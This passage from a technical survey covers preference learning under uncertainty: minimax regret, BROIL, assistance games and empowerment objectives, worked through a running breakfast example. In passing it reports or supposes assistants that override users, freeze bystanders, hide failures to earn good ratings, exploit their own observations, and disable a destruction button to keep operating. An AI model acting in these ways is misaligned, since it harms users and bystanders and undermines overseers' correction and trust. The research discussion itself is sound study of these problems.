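Much earlier work on robust planning used *maximin*, which picks the policy with the best worst-case value. In the example so far, maximin also picks juice. The two rules separate if Maya might be ill, in which case no drink does her much good:

| Drink | Worth to a coffee drinker | Worth to a tea drinker | Worth if she is ill | Worst value | Largest regret |
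|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Tea | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Juice | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Water | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

A system using maximin brings water because it chooses based on the worst case, even though the drink hardly matters in that case. A system using minimax regret still brings juice because a policy incurs regret only where another policy would have done better.

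Regret is harder to compute than maximin. A maximin problem can be solved one step at a time, but regret depends on a single reward function that must stay the same throughout. Regan and Boutilier's algorithm starts with a short list of reward functions and finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret on that list. It then searches the whole set for the reward function under which this policy has the most regret, adds it to the list and repeats until the search finds nothing worse. A few rounds are usually enough, but the exact search is feasible only for small problems. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

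### Asking only about what matters

A system can also use the largest regret to decide when to stop asking questions. In the drinks example, a reliable answer would cut the largest regret from 4 to 0. If the person can accept a loss of 4, the system doesn't need to ask.

Regan and Boutilier used questions of the form "is this reward at least $b$?", where $b$ lies halfway between the current limits on the reward. Their system asks about a reward when the limits are far apart and its own policy, or the rival policy against which its regret is largest, often collects that reward. On 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. By then it had removed only about a third of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the limits. A method that always asked about the reward with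 the widest limits removed 84% of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly.

The reduction in questions was greater in a larger problem, in which a system divides computing resources between two servers. The system asked questions about roughly 12% of the problem's 900 rewards, and regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. When the equivalent maximin method chose the questions, the system asked questions about 68% of the rewards.

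These were simulations in which every answer was correct. A person would struggle to say whether a single step is worth at least 3.5, and one wrong answer could permanently exclude the true reward function. Regan and Boutilier suggest rephrasing each question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, and leave mistaken answers to future work.

### Preferences that no evidence can separate

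Sets seem well suited to the ambiguity in Maya's grinding. Her behaviour doesn't show whether she enjoys grinding beans or hates it, so a Bayesian system's choice depends on its prior. It would have the robot grind overnight unless the prior probability that she enjoys it was at least 82%. A system that compares regrets doesn't need that probability. It would have the robot grind overnight because the most that can lose is 1.8, if she enjoys grinding, while leaving the beans alone can lose 8.2, if she hates it.

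But those are only two of the reward functions that fit. If the set includes every one that fits with rewards between −20 and 20, the worst losses become 21.8 for grinding the beans and 16.2 for leaving them alone, so minimax regret now favors leaving them alone. The 21.8 comes from an implausible reward function in which Maya values grinding at 20 and drinking the result at −18. An expected-value calculation would give that function almost no weight, but under minimax regret it determines the choice. Choosing the limits of the set can therefore matter as much as choosing a prior.

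*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives a general way to measure how much such ambiguity can reduce performance. It proposes choosing the option with the best worst-case performance across all reward functions that fit the feedback. Its algorithm, Rob-ReL, does this for one kind of task, judging which of two policies a person would prefer, and has guarantees on how much data and computation it needs.

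### When the set is too large

A large enough set leaves no good policy. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves this for regret measured as a share of what was at stake:

$$\text{proportional regret} = \frac{V_r^* - V_r(\pi)}{V_r^* - V_r^{\min}}$$

$V_r^*$ and $V_r^{\min}$ are the returns of the best and worst policies for $r$. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change any preference, but it makes ordinary regret ten times larger, while this version of regret stays the same.

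Suppose the set contains some reward function and its exact reverse. A policy that loses a share $x$ of what is at stake under the first loses $1-x$ under the second. Either $x$ or $1-x$ is at least a half, so every policy loses at least half in the worst case. Juice did better in the earlier example because both kinds of drinker liked it. If we add someone with the coffee drinker's tastes reversed, who values tea at 10, juice at 4 and coffee at 0, choosing juice can lose 6. No choice, even a random one, keeps the worst loss below 5.

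Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion from a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues. The theorem applies to their problem because, without assumptions about how people choose, behaviour cannot distinguish a preference from its reverse. It also applies to a designer who knows only that every reward lies between the same two limits, because the set of such rewards includes the reverse of each one. Even without a prior, someone still has to supply assumptions in another form.

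The objection has less force where outcomes divide into clear successes and failures. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) concerns agents in unknown environments, but its argument also applies to unknown preferences. It considers cases where some policy succeeds whenever success is possible. That policy can lose only the difference between a better and a worse success or, where nothing succeeds, between a better and a worse failure. A policy that fails where success is possible loses the whole gap between success and failure. If that gap is larger than those differences, minimax regret must pick a policy that succeeds wherever any can. Juice fits this description if 6 counts as a success, since the successes differ by at most 4 and the gap down to failure is 6.

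Later correction helps too. Turner considers an agent that someone will switch to the best policy after $t$ steps, and that can always return to its starting point within $k$ steps. Its proportional regret is then at most

$$1 - \gamma^{\,t+k}$$

For ten steps in total, this is about 10% with a discount of 0.99. With a discount of 0.9 it rises to 65%, which is no better than the half that Turner's theorem already allows. The result also fails if the agent must make an irreversible choice before the correction arrives. Turner calls it optimistic to assume that a supervisor can install any policy, and he concludes in favour of moving away from minimising worst-case regret.

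### Between the average and the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, bring probabilities back and use them to limit caution. Their method, BROIL, scores a policy by

$$\lambda \cdot \text{average return} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{average return in the worst cases}$$

The worst cases make up a fixed share of the probability, such as the worst 5%, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the overall average. The average over the worst cases is called *conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance.

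If the system is 90% sure that Maya is a coffee drinker, coffee is worth 9 on average and 0 in the worst 5% of cases. Juice is worth 6 in both, so the system brings coffee only if $\lambda$ is above two-thirds. If it is 99% sure, she is a tea drinker in only a fifth of the worst 5% of cases, so coffee is worth 8 on average across them. The system then brings coffee whatever $\lambda$ is, whereas under minimax regret it would still bring juice.

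Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a factory that can replace the parts of an ageing machine or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive. A policy based only on the average never replaced any parts. One based only on the worst 1% of cases always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Policies that weighed both had slightly lower average returns but much smaller losses in the worst cases.

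In a second test, the system saw a demonstrator cross white squares on a grid and had to decide how to act near red squares, whose penalty it did not know. When the researchers measured caution by total return, the most cautious policy still took a shortcut through red, because white squares might carry a penalty too and the shortcut ended the trip sooner. The most cautious policy avoided red altogether when they measured caution by return relative to the demonstrator's. Both are defensible ways to define a "bad case", and a designer has to choose one.

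BROIL can solve problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop, but errors in its probabilities carry over into its decisions. In the example of half-asleep Maya, even the worst 5% of the posterior contains only hypotheses in which she loves coffee, so making BROIL more cautious doesn't change what it does.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a similar compromise for language models. It replaces an uncertain reward $r$ by

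$$\tilde{r} = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

A large $\tau$ gives nearly the average reward, and a $\tau$ close to zero gives nearly the worst case. If the uncertain reward is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula becomes $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\tau)$. Suppose one response has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3. At $\tau = 2$ they score 4.75 and 3.75, so the safer response scores higher. At $\tau = 10$ they score 4.95 and 5.55, so the riskier one does. In the paper, $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty that RLHF already uses to keep the model close to its starting point, so loosening that penalty automatically adds caution about uncertain rewards.

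A system can also keep a set of probability distributions, which is called *imprecise probability*. Suppose it knows only that the probability that Maya is a coffee drinker is between 50% and 80%. Coffee is then worth between 5 and 8 on average. Across that range, coffee is worth at most 1 less than the best drink at each probability, and juice at most 2 less, so coffee is the better single choice. If the range is 30% to 80%, coffee can be worth 4 less, and juice is better. This method is equivalent to maximizing expected value when the range is a single number, and to minimax regret when the range is 0% to 100%.

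Researchers have begun to apply such sets to preference learning. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a learned reward model as only a rough guide to what a population of users wants. It considers every distribution over reward functions within a certain distance of the learned one, and trains the system to minimize the worst-case regret across them. As with Maya's drinks, only the average reward of each response matters, which makes the calculation much simpler. The designer must still choose the distance.

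### Learning from results

All of these methods choose a policy from what the system already believes or cannot rule out. If the system deals with a person many times and observes how well each attempt went, it can learn from results instead. Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a version of the assistance game that repeats for $T$ rounds. In each round:

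1. The person sees their current preference, $\theta^{(t)}$, and acts.
2. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on the preference and both actions.

The person's preference can change every round in any pattern. The assistant needs no prior over preferences and no model of how they change, but it has to learn what the person's actions mean.

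Suppose that over 100 mornings Maya wants coffee on 50, tea on 30 and cocoa on 20. Each morning she can press one of two unlabelled buttons, and the assistant then brings a drink, scoring 1 point if it is the one she wants. Two buttons can't distinguish three drinks, so the best arrangement uses one for coffee and the other for tea, which scores 80 points, but nobody has told the assistant which button means which drink.

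*Assistance regret* measures how far the pair fall short of the best fixed arrangement they could have chosen with hindsight:

$$\text{assistance regret} = \alpha \cdot \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_A} W(\pi_H, \pi_A) - W_{\text{pair}}$$

$\pi_H$ maps each preference to the person's action, and $\pi_A$ maps each action to the assistant's response. $W(\pi_H, \pi_A)$ is the total reward these two policies would have earned over all $T$ rounds, and $W_{\text{pair}}$ is the total the pair earned. The pair's total is compared with the full 80 when $\alpha = 1$, and with the fraction $\alpha$ of 80 when $\alpha$ is smaller.

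Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give two pairs of efficient algorithms, each with one algorithm for the person and one for the assistant. Both pairs have guarantees for $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, about 63%. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret grows in proportion to $T^{3/4}$ for the first pair and $T^{1/2}$ for the second. In both cases regret grows more slowly than $T$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, which is called a *no-regret* guarantee. Halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds with the first pair and four times as many with the second. No method can improve on $T^{1/2}$ by more than logarithmic factors, because telling apart two almost equally good responses takes that much trial and error.

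### How the two sides learn to cooperate

The person's algorithm does the planning. It considers the preferences so far, works out a good arrangement for both sides and carries out the person's half. The assistant runs a separate learner for each button. Each learner tracks which response to its button has earned the most, and adapts if that changes.

The proof splits the total regret into the regret of the plan itself and what the pair lose while the assistant catches up after each change of plan. The person should therefore change plans rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues modify existing methods so that each side behaves this way.

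The faster pair avoids most of the catching up by using a code. Before the first round, the two sides agree on a random sequence of button presses that means "new plan", and on a way to spell out the plan after it. The sequence is long enough that it will almost never occur by accident. When the plan changes, the person sends the sequence and then the new plan, and the assistant immediately switches to its half of that plan.

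### Why 63%?

The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially. Ten preferences, ten buttons and ten responses give $10^{20}$ arrangements, so an efficient algorithm cannot check them all. It can instead use *submodularity*, which means that each extra response helps less when the assistant already has good ones.

Suppose Maya has eight equally common breakfast wishes and two buttons, each of which makes the assistant bring one tray. The first tray satisfies wishes 1 to 4, the second satisfies 5 to 8, and the third satisfies 3 to 6. The first two together satisfy all eight wishes. But an algorithm that adds one tray at a time could start with the third, since each tray satisfies four wishes, and adding either of the others would then bring the total to only six.

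With $k$ interchangeable buttons, the best tray to add always closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the optimum. After $k$ additions, at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the original gap is left. This is a quarter for two buttons, as in the example, and rises toward $1/e$, or about 37%, as the number of buttons grows, so at least 63% of the gap is always closed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate method to get the same 63% guarantee when the buttons are not interchangeable, for example because pressing one takes more effort.

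No efficient method can guarantee more unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions a computer can efficiently check (RP = NP), which few computer scientists believe. Choosing trays to satisfy as many wishes as possible is the classic *maximum coverage* problem, and in 1998 Uriel Feige proved that beating 63% on it is NP-hard. Someone who had an efficient learning algorithm with a better factor could turn any coverage problem into an assistance game, run the algorithm on random wishes until the average regret was small, and use the trays it chose. Because this procedure uses random draws, it would show that RP = NP.

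The 63% guarantee holds even in the hardest games, and a pair may do much better in an easy one. But it can be weak. In the example with 100 mornings, 63% of the best score is about 51 correct drinks, and an assistant that ignored the buttons and always brought coffee would get 50.

The guarantee is also uninformative for many rounds. The first bound includes a factor that grows with the number of actions and is about 100 when each side has ten. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret then exceeds the total possible reward for about the first 100 million rounds. For the faster pair, it does so for about the first 40,000. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that this dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

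### What the learning guarantee assumes

The no-regret guarantee assumes that the assistant observes the true reward after every round. This removes much of the difficulty of inferring preferences, because the assistant can find out what works without knowing why. A real assistant would see only a rating, a smile or a complaint. An agent can get good ratings by hiding its failures, and a no-regret algorithm would learn to earn good ratings. Its guarantee would then apply to the ratings instead of the true reward.

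A system that learns by trial and error will sometimes respond badly. In the model, a bad response loses at most one round's reward and has no later consequences. That assumption is reasonable for drinks but not for medicines or house sales. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave two cases to future work: longer interactions, in which the effects of one action carry over to the next, and games in which the assistant knows things that the person does not.

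A second assumption is that the person follows the prescribed algorithm. The assistant can use any learner that adapts quickly enough, but the person has to solve an optimisation problem each round and stick to the resulting plan. The faster pair of algorithms requires even more of the person. With two buttons, three drinks and 10,000 mornings, signalling a new plan takes 27 presses and sending it takes another four. Each time the plan changed, Maya would spend a month pressing buttons in code and accepting whatever drinks arrived. The algorithms are more plausible if the "person" is another program, or an app that translates what Maya wants into signals.

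*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* makes much weaker assumptions about the person, but still assumes that their reward function never changes. Neither set of results covers an ordinary person whose preferences change and who follows no particular algorithm.

Finally, the sequence of preferences must be fixed before the game begins. It can include changes caused by the weather or a new job, but not a taste for tea that Maya acquires because the assistant keeps bringing tea. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails if preferences can respond to past play in the worst possible way. With three preferences and two buttons, there is always some preference that the pair will satisfy at most half the time, because each side has to choose without knowing what the other will do. If such a preference comes up every round, the pair earn at most half the possible reward,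 while the best arrangement in hindsight earns at least two-thirds. The pair therefore fall short by an average of at least a sixth of a drink per morning, no matter how long the game lasts.

That proof measures regret against the full benchmark, but with five or more preferences and one button too few, the same reasoning shows that the 63% version fails too. People do not choose their tastes to thwart an assistant, so their milder reactions may do less damage. Those reactions would still undermine the benchmark, which is what another arrangement would have scored on the same sequence of preferences. If the drinks shape Maya's taste, another arrangement would have produced a different sequence.

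## Can a system help without inferring preferences?

Suppose Maya is stuck in a corner of her kitchen with heavy boxes on both sides. A robot that moves the boxes will help her whether she wants to reach the kettle, the fridge or the door. The robot doesn't need to assign probabilities to her possible preferences, or have the set of candidate preferences that worst-case planning relies on. Moving the boxes also still helps if her preferences have changed since yesterday.

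*Empowerment* turns this idea into an objective. It measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. An assistant that maximises it tries to keep many outcomes within the person's reach and lets the person choose among them.

### Counting what a person can bring about

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 to describe one agent's control over its surroundings. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used it to train assistants. The empowerment of a person in state $s$ is

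$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_T)} I(a_1,\dots,a_T;\; s_T \mid s)$$

Here $a_1,\dots,a_T$ are the person's next $T$ actions and $s_T$ is the state after them. $I$ is the *mutual information*, the number of bits the actions reveal about that state. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions, and engineers call it the capacity of the channel from actions to states. If the effect of every action is certain, the capacity equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different end states the actions can lead to.

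Suppose Maya's kitchen floor has nine tiles in a three-by-three square. She has two moves, and in each she can step to a neighbouring tile or stay where she is.

| Situation | Tiles where she can end up | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In a corner, with boxes on both neighbouring tiles | 1 | 0 bits |
| The robot has carried one box out of the room | 4 | 2 bits |
| The robot has carried both out | 6 | 2.6 bits |
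| In the middle of an empty floor | 9 | 3.2 bits |

Outcomes count only if her actions affect them. If the floor were so slippery that she slid to a random tile whatever she did, she could end up anywhere, but her empowerment would be zero.

### When the true goal is not on the list

Du and colleagues compared this objective with goal inference. In their simulation, a person walks towards a goal on a grid, and an assistant that cannot see the goal moves blocks out of the way. The goal-inference assistant used belief tracking over a list of candidate goals. The table shows how often the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in successful trials.

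| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference with two candidates, including the true goal | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference with two candidates, without the true goal | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Goal inference with every square as a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

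Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so nothing changed until time ran out. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block. But when the list of goals was short and correct, goal inference got the person to the goal sooner.

In a second test, 20 people played Lunar Lander with an assistant that shared the controls but could not see the landing site. Calculating empowerment in full would have been too slow, so the assistant earned a bonus for how widely the lander's final positions varied across ten random continuations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this assistant and 17% with one trained without the bonus. The assistant had learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. When the bonus was too large, the assistant overrode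 the player and hovered, because landing would have limited the positions the lander could still reach.

### Learning the measure in larger worlds

Counting end states becomes impractical in large environments. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead measure *effective empowerment*, which uses the actions a person actually takes and not the best possible way of exerting influence:

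$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a_t;\; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The state $s^+$ lies a random number of steps in the future. To estimate the information, their method learns *successor representations*, which summarise the states likely to follow from the present one. One representation includes the person's latest action and another leaves it out. The assistant's reward is the difference between their predictions:

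$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}$$

If stepping left raises the probability that Maya will soon be at the fridge from 30% to 60%, and she gets there, the reward is one bit. If she would have ended up there whatever she did, the reward is zero.

On the grid task with two blocks, this method eventually did as well as AvE but learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues also tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook trained by imitation:

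| Kitchen layout | Successor representations | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Reward inference did only slightly better than the random assistant in one kitchen and worse in the other two, so it was a weak baseline. The assistant's margin over the random assistant, between 21% and 40%, is therefore more informative than its margin over reward inference. In one kitchen, the assistant followed the cook's lead. It waited for the cook to put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full and finishing that dish might have been quicker.

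### Coding assistants that stop at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Much of a program is routine, and typing a predictable line has little influence on what the program becomes. The assistant should therefore write those lines and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

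The training data for such an assistant came from existing programs, each cut at a random point. A language model estimated the probability of the text that followed, and the assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5. The first three have a combined probability of 92%, and the fourth lowers it to 46%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant would learn to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

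In simulations, this nearly tripled a programmer's average success rate compared with ordinary training on the same programs. The simulated programmer was the same language model that had written those programs, which probably made it easier to predict, although the method also won when a different model took that part. Ellis and colleagues then ran a blind study with 18 people, comparing their assistant with an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion:

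| Measure | Trained for empowerment | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The programmers liked an assistant that interrupted and guessed less, but this doesn't show that it gave them more influence, because the method measures only how predictable text is. A variable's name can be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does. The method also brings back a little of the inference it was meant to avoid, because predicting what someone will type next is close to inferring what they intend.

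*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures an AI agent's own empowerment as a sign of how capable it is. Training an assistant to maximise its own empowerment would be dangerous, because it would reward the assistant for gaining power.

### Options that nobody wants

Myers and colleagues prove that effective empowerment can substitute for reward when the person is Boltzmann-rational and the horizon is long enough. Under these conditions, high effective empowerment guarantees a high return, averaged over all the reward functions the person might have. The proof assumes that those reward functions are spread evenly over every state of the world, which means Maya would be as likely to care about the angle of a teaspoon as about her coffee.

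*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an assistant that maximises empowerment can make the wrong choice when people care about only a few things. In a kitchen version of the example, Maya has three steps in which to use either a drinks machine with four drinks or a panel of seven lights, and the assistant can make only one of them work. With the panel, she can switch one light or do nothing at each step, which gives $8^3 = 512$ possible sequences, or 9 bits. With the machine, she can get one of the four drinks at one of the three steps, or no drink, which gives 13 sequences, or 3.7 bits. The assistant therefore makes the panel work, even though a drink is all she could want. Adding lights or steps widens the gap without limit.

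Swapping the labels on the machine's buttons would not change her empowerment either, since each button would still control one drink. But if she didn't know about the swap, she would get the wrong drink every time.

The remedy that Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose is to count goals instead of states. For each goal $g$ that a person might have, let $C_g$ be the probability that they would achieve it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

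$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. With $\zeta = 2$, four drinks that Maya can certainly get are worth 2 bits, and four that each arrive half the time are worth 0. The lights add nothing.

This measure also accounts for mistakes. Suppose the drink Maya wants is worth 2 to her, the others are worth 0 and her temperature is 1. A menu of two drinks then gives her 0.63 bits and a menu of six gives 1.09, but a menu of 20 gives only 0.65 because she picks the wrong drink so often. Ordinary empowerment would keep rising with the length of the menu, to 4.3 bits for 20 drinks.

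The drawback is that someone has to supply a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue each one. An error in either can mislead the system, much as it misleads goal inference, although the system never has to determine which goal the person has. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a system could game the choice of the list. So far, the evidence for the proposal consists of proofs and toy models.

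### A person who knows what they want

Many worthwhile choices close off others. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can no longer travel as freely. An assistant that maximised their options might try to discourage them from having the child. The hovering lander is a small example of the same conflict. In the grid experiment, the person took nearly twice as long to leave the centre as when the assistant inferred the goal correctly.

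Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, an assistant has a reason to obey eventually, because a person whose orders it never carries out cannot achieve any goal that depends on those orders. It may ask for confirmation first, and in one of their models, a person who makes mistakes 10% of the time has to confirm an order once.

In most versions of another model, the same reasoning leads the system to let people pause it but disable a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this system has no beliefs about what people want, so it learns nothing about their preferences from their decision to press the button.

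A hybrid could recover some of what is lost. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by a probability that the system learns from the person's behaviour. With equal weights, the system would simply empower the person. As it gathered evidence, it would come to act like an ordinary assistant. Du and colleagues also favour combining the two approaches. Empowerment seems most sensible as a fallback for when the system doesn't know the goal or may have the wrong list of possible goals.

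### The people nearby

Helping one person can hinder another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's actions had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 random layouts.

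| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when it maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

This is a problem for assistance in general, and goal inference made it worse, though the differences in the first two rows could be chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant assumed the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's options, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

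The comparison with a random assistant affects these figures. In some layouts, the bystander started trapped and the assistant left them there. This counts as disempowerment because random moves would sometimes have freed them.

In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, an assistant trained on the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and there is no agreed way to decide how much weight each person should get.

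Heitzig and Potham build a strong preference for equality into their objective. In its simplest form, the combined power of several people is $-\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-I_h}$, where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$. Two people with 2 bits of power each score 1, while one with 4 bits and one with none score about −0.09. The score stays below 0 however powerful the first person becomes, unless the second person also gains some power.

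### What the system can see

An assistant that uses empowerment doesn't need to infer hidden preferences, but it can still go wrong when facts are hidden. If the robot can't tell that the fridge is locked, it will clear a path to the fridge and count that as help. Myers and colleagues' method must observe the person's actions and assumes that the person and the assistant see the same state. They warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could exploit the measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also assume full observability throughout.

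Someone must also decide what counts as a different state. The count in the kitchen example included only tiles. If it had also included which way up each of ten mugs stood, Maya could have gained 10 bits by turning mugs over, given enough time. A designer who leaves the mugs out has judged that they don't matter to Maya, which is a judgement about her preferences.

Any such count would leave out some losses of power, such as the distorted beliefs and value judgements that Sharma and colleagues looked for in conversations with Claude. The researchers suggest that assistants periodically check in with users, which would still mean asking them.

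### Is there a true preference to find?

Empowerment methods avoid preferences because they are hard to infer. A more radical objection is that people often have no complete set of preferences to infer. Heitzig and Potham point out that assistance games require a true utility function to exist, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's values are often too varied to measure on a single scale. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not settle whether people have complete preferences, because it assumes that a person can rank any two options.

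Suppose Maya has to choose between a job near her parents and a more interesting one abroad, and after long thought she finds neither better. An extra £100 a year for one of them doesn't decide it, so the jobs aren't exactly equal to her. No utility function fits these preferences, because a function that gave the jobs equal values would have to rank the improved one higher.

A defender of utility functions can reply that Maya has a ranking but has not discovered it yet. Her behaviour would hardly help to decide between the two views. If she had to choose many times and split her choices evenly, the Boltzmann formula would rate the jobs as equally good, and £100 would barely change its predictions. The distinction still matters for an assistant, which can pick either job for her without loss if they are equal, but should explain them and leave the decision to her if they are incomparable.

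Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values as the need arises, so a preference expressed in one setting may not apply in another. They accept reward functions for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another, but they object to using them for an assistant that helps with all of a person's life.

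### Norms for a role

Their alternative is to align each system with standards that suit its social role, as people judge a doctor or a teacher by the standards of the job. For a general assistant they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, who

- does not assume that it knows what the person wants, or that a preference carries over from one setting to another;
- helps the person to make hard choices without making them on the person's behalf;
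- respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them;
- takes other people into account, and may refuse to harm them.

The last point protects bystanders, which serving one user's preferences does not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works partly like this. People who compare a chatbot's responses usually judge whether the responses are helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than which they would personally enjoy. On this view, their comparisons are evidence about a standard. Methods that train a model on written principles make the standard more explicit.

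But norms have to be interpreted too. If Maya asks for coffee at four o'clock and often sleeps badly, the assistant could respect her autonomy by serving it, but respecting her deeper values might mean mentioning her sleep. Which is better depends on how much she cares about sleep, so the assistant still has to infer her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that it would need to learn what each user wants, but treat that as separate from learning how to help. Written rules do not remove ambiguity either, as the ambiguous constraints in AM-Bench showed.

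Norms also change, and some are bad. Few people today would want an assistant that met 1950's standards for a good secretary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive, and want everyone affected to negotiate the standards for AI systems. A system that learns norms from people's judgements would still have to determine whether an unusual judgement reflects a new norm, a new situation or one person's mistake, just as a system that infers preferences has to determine why Maya chose tea. Learning norms would have one advantage over tracking her taste, because people can write a norm down, debate it publicly and announce when they have changed it.
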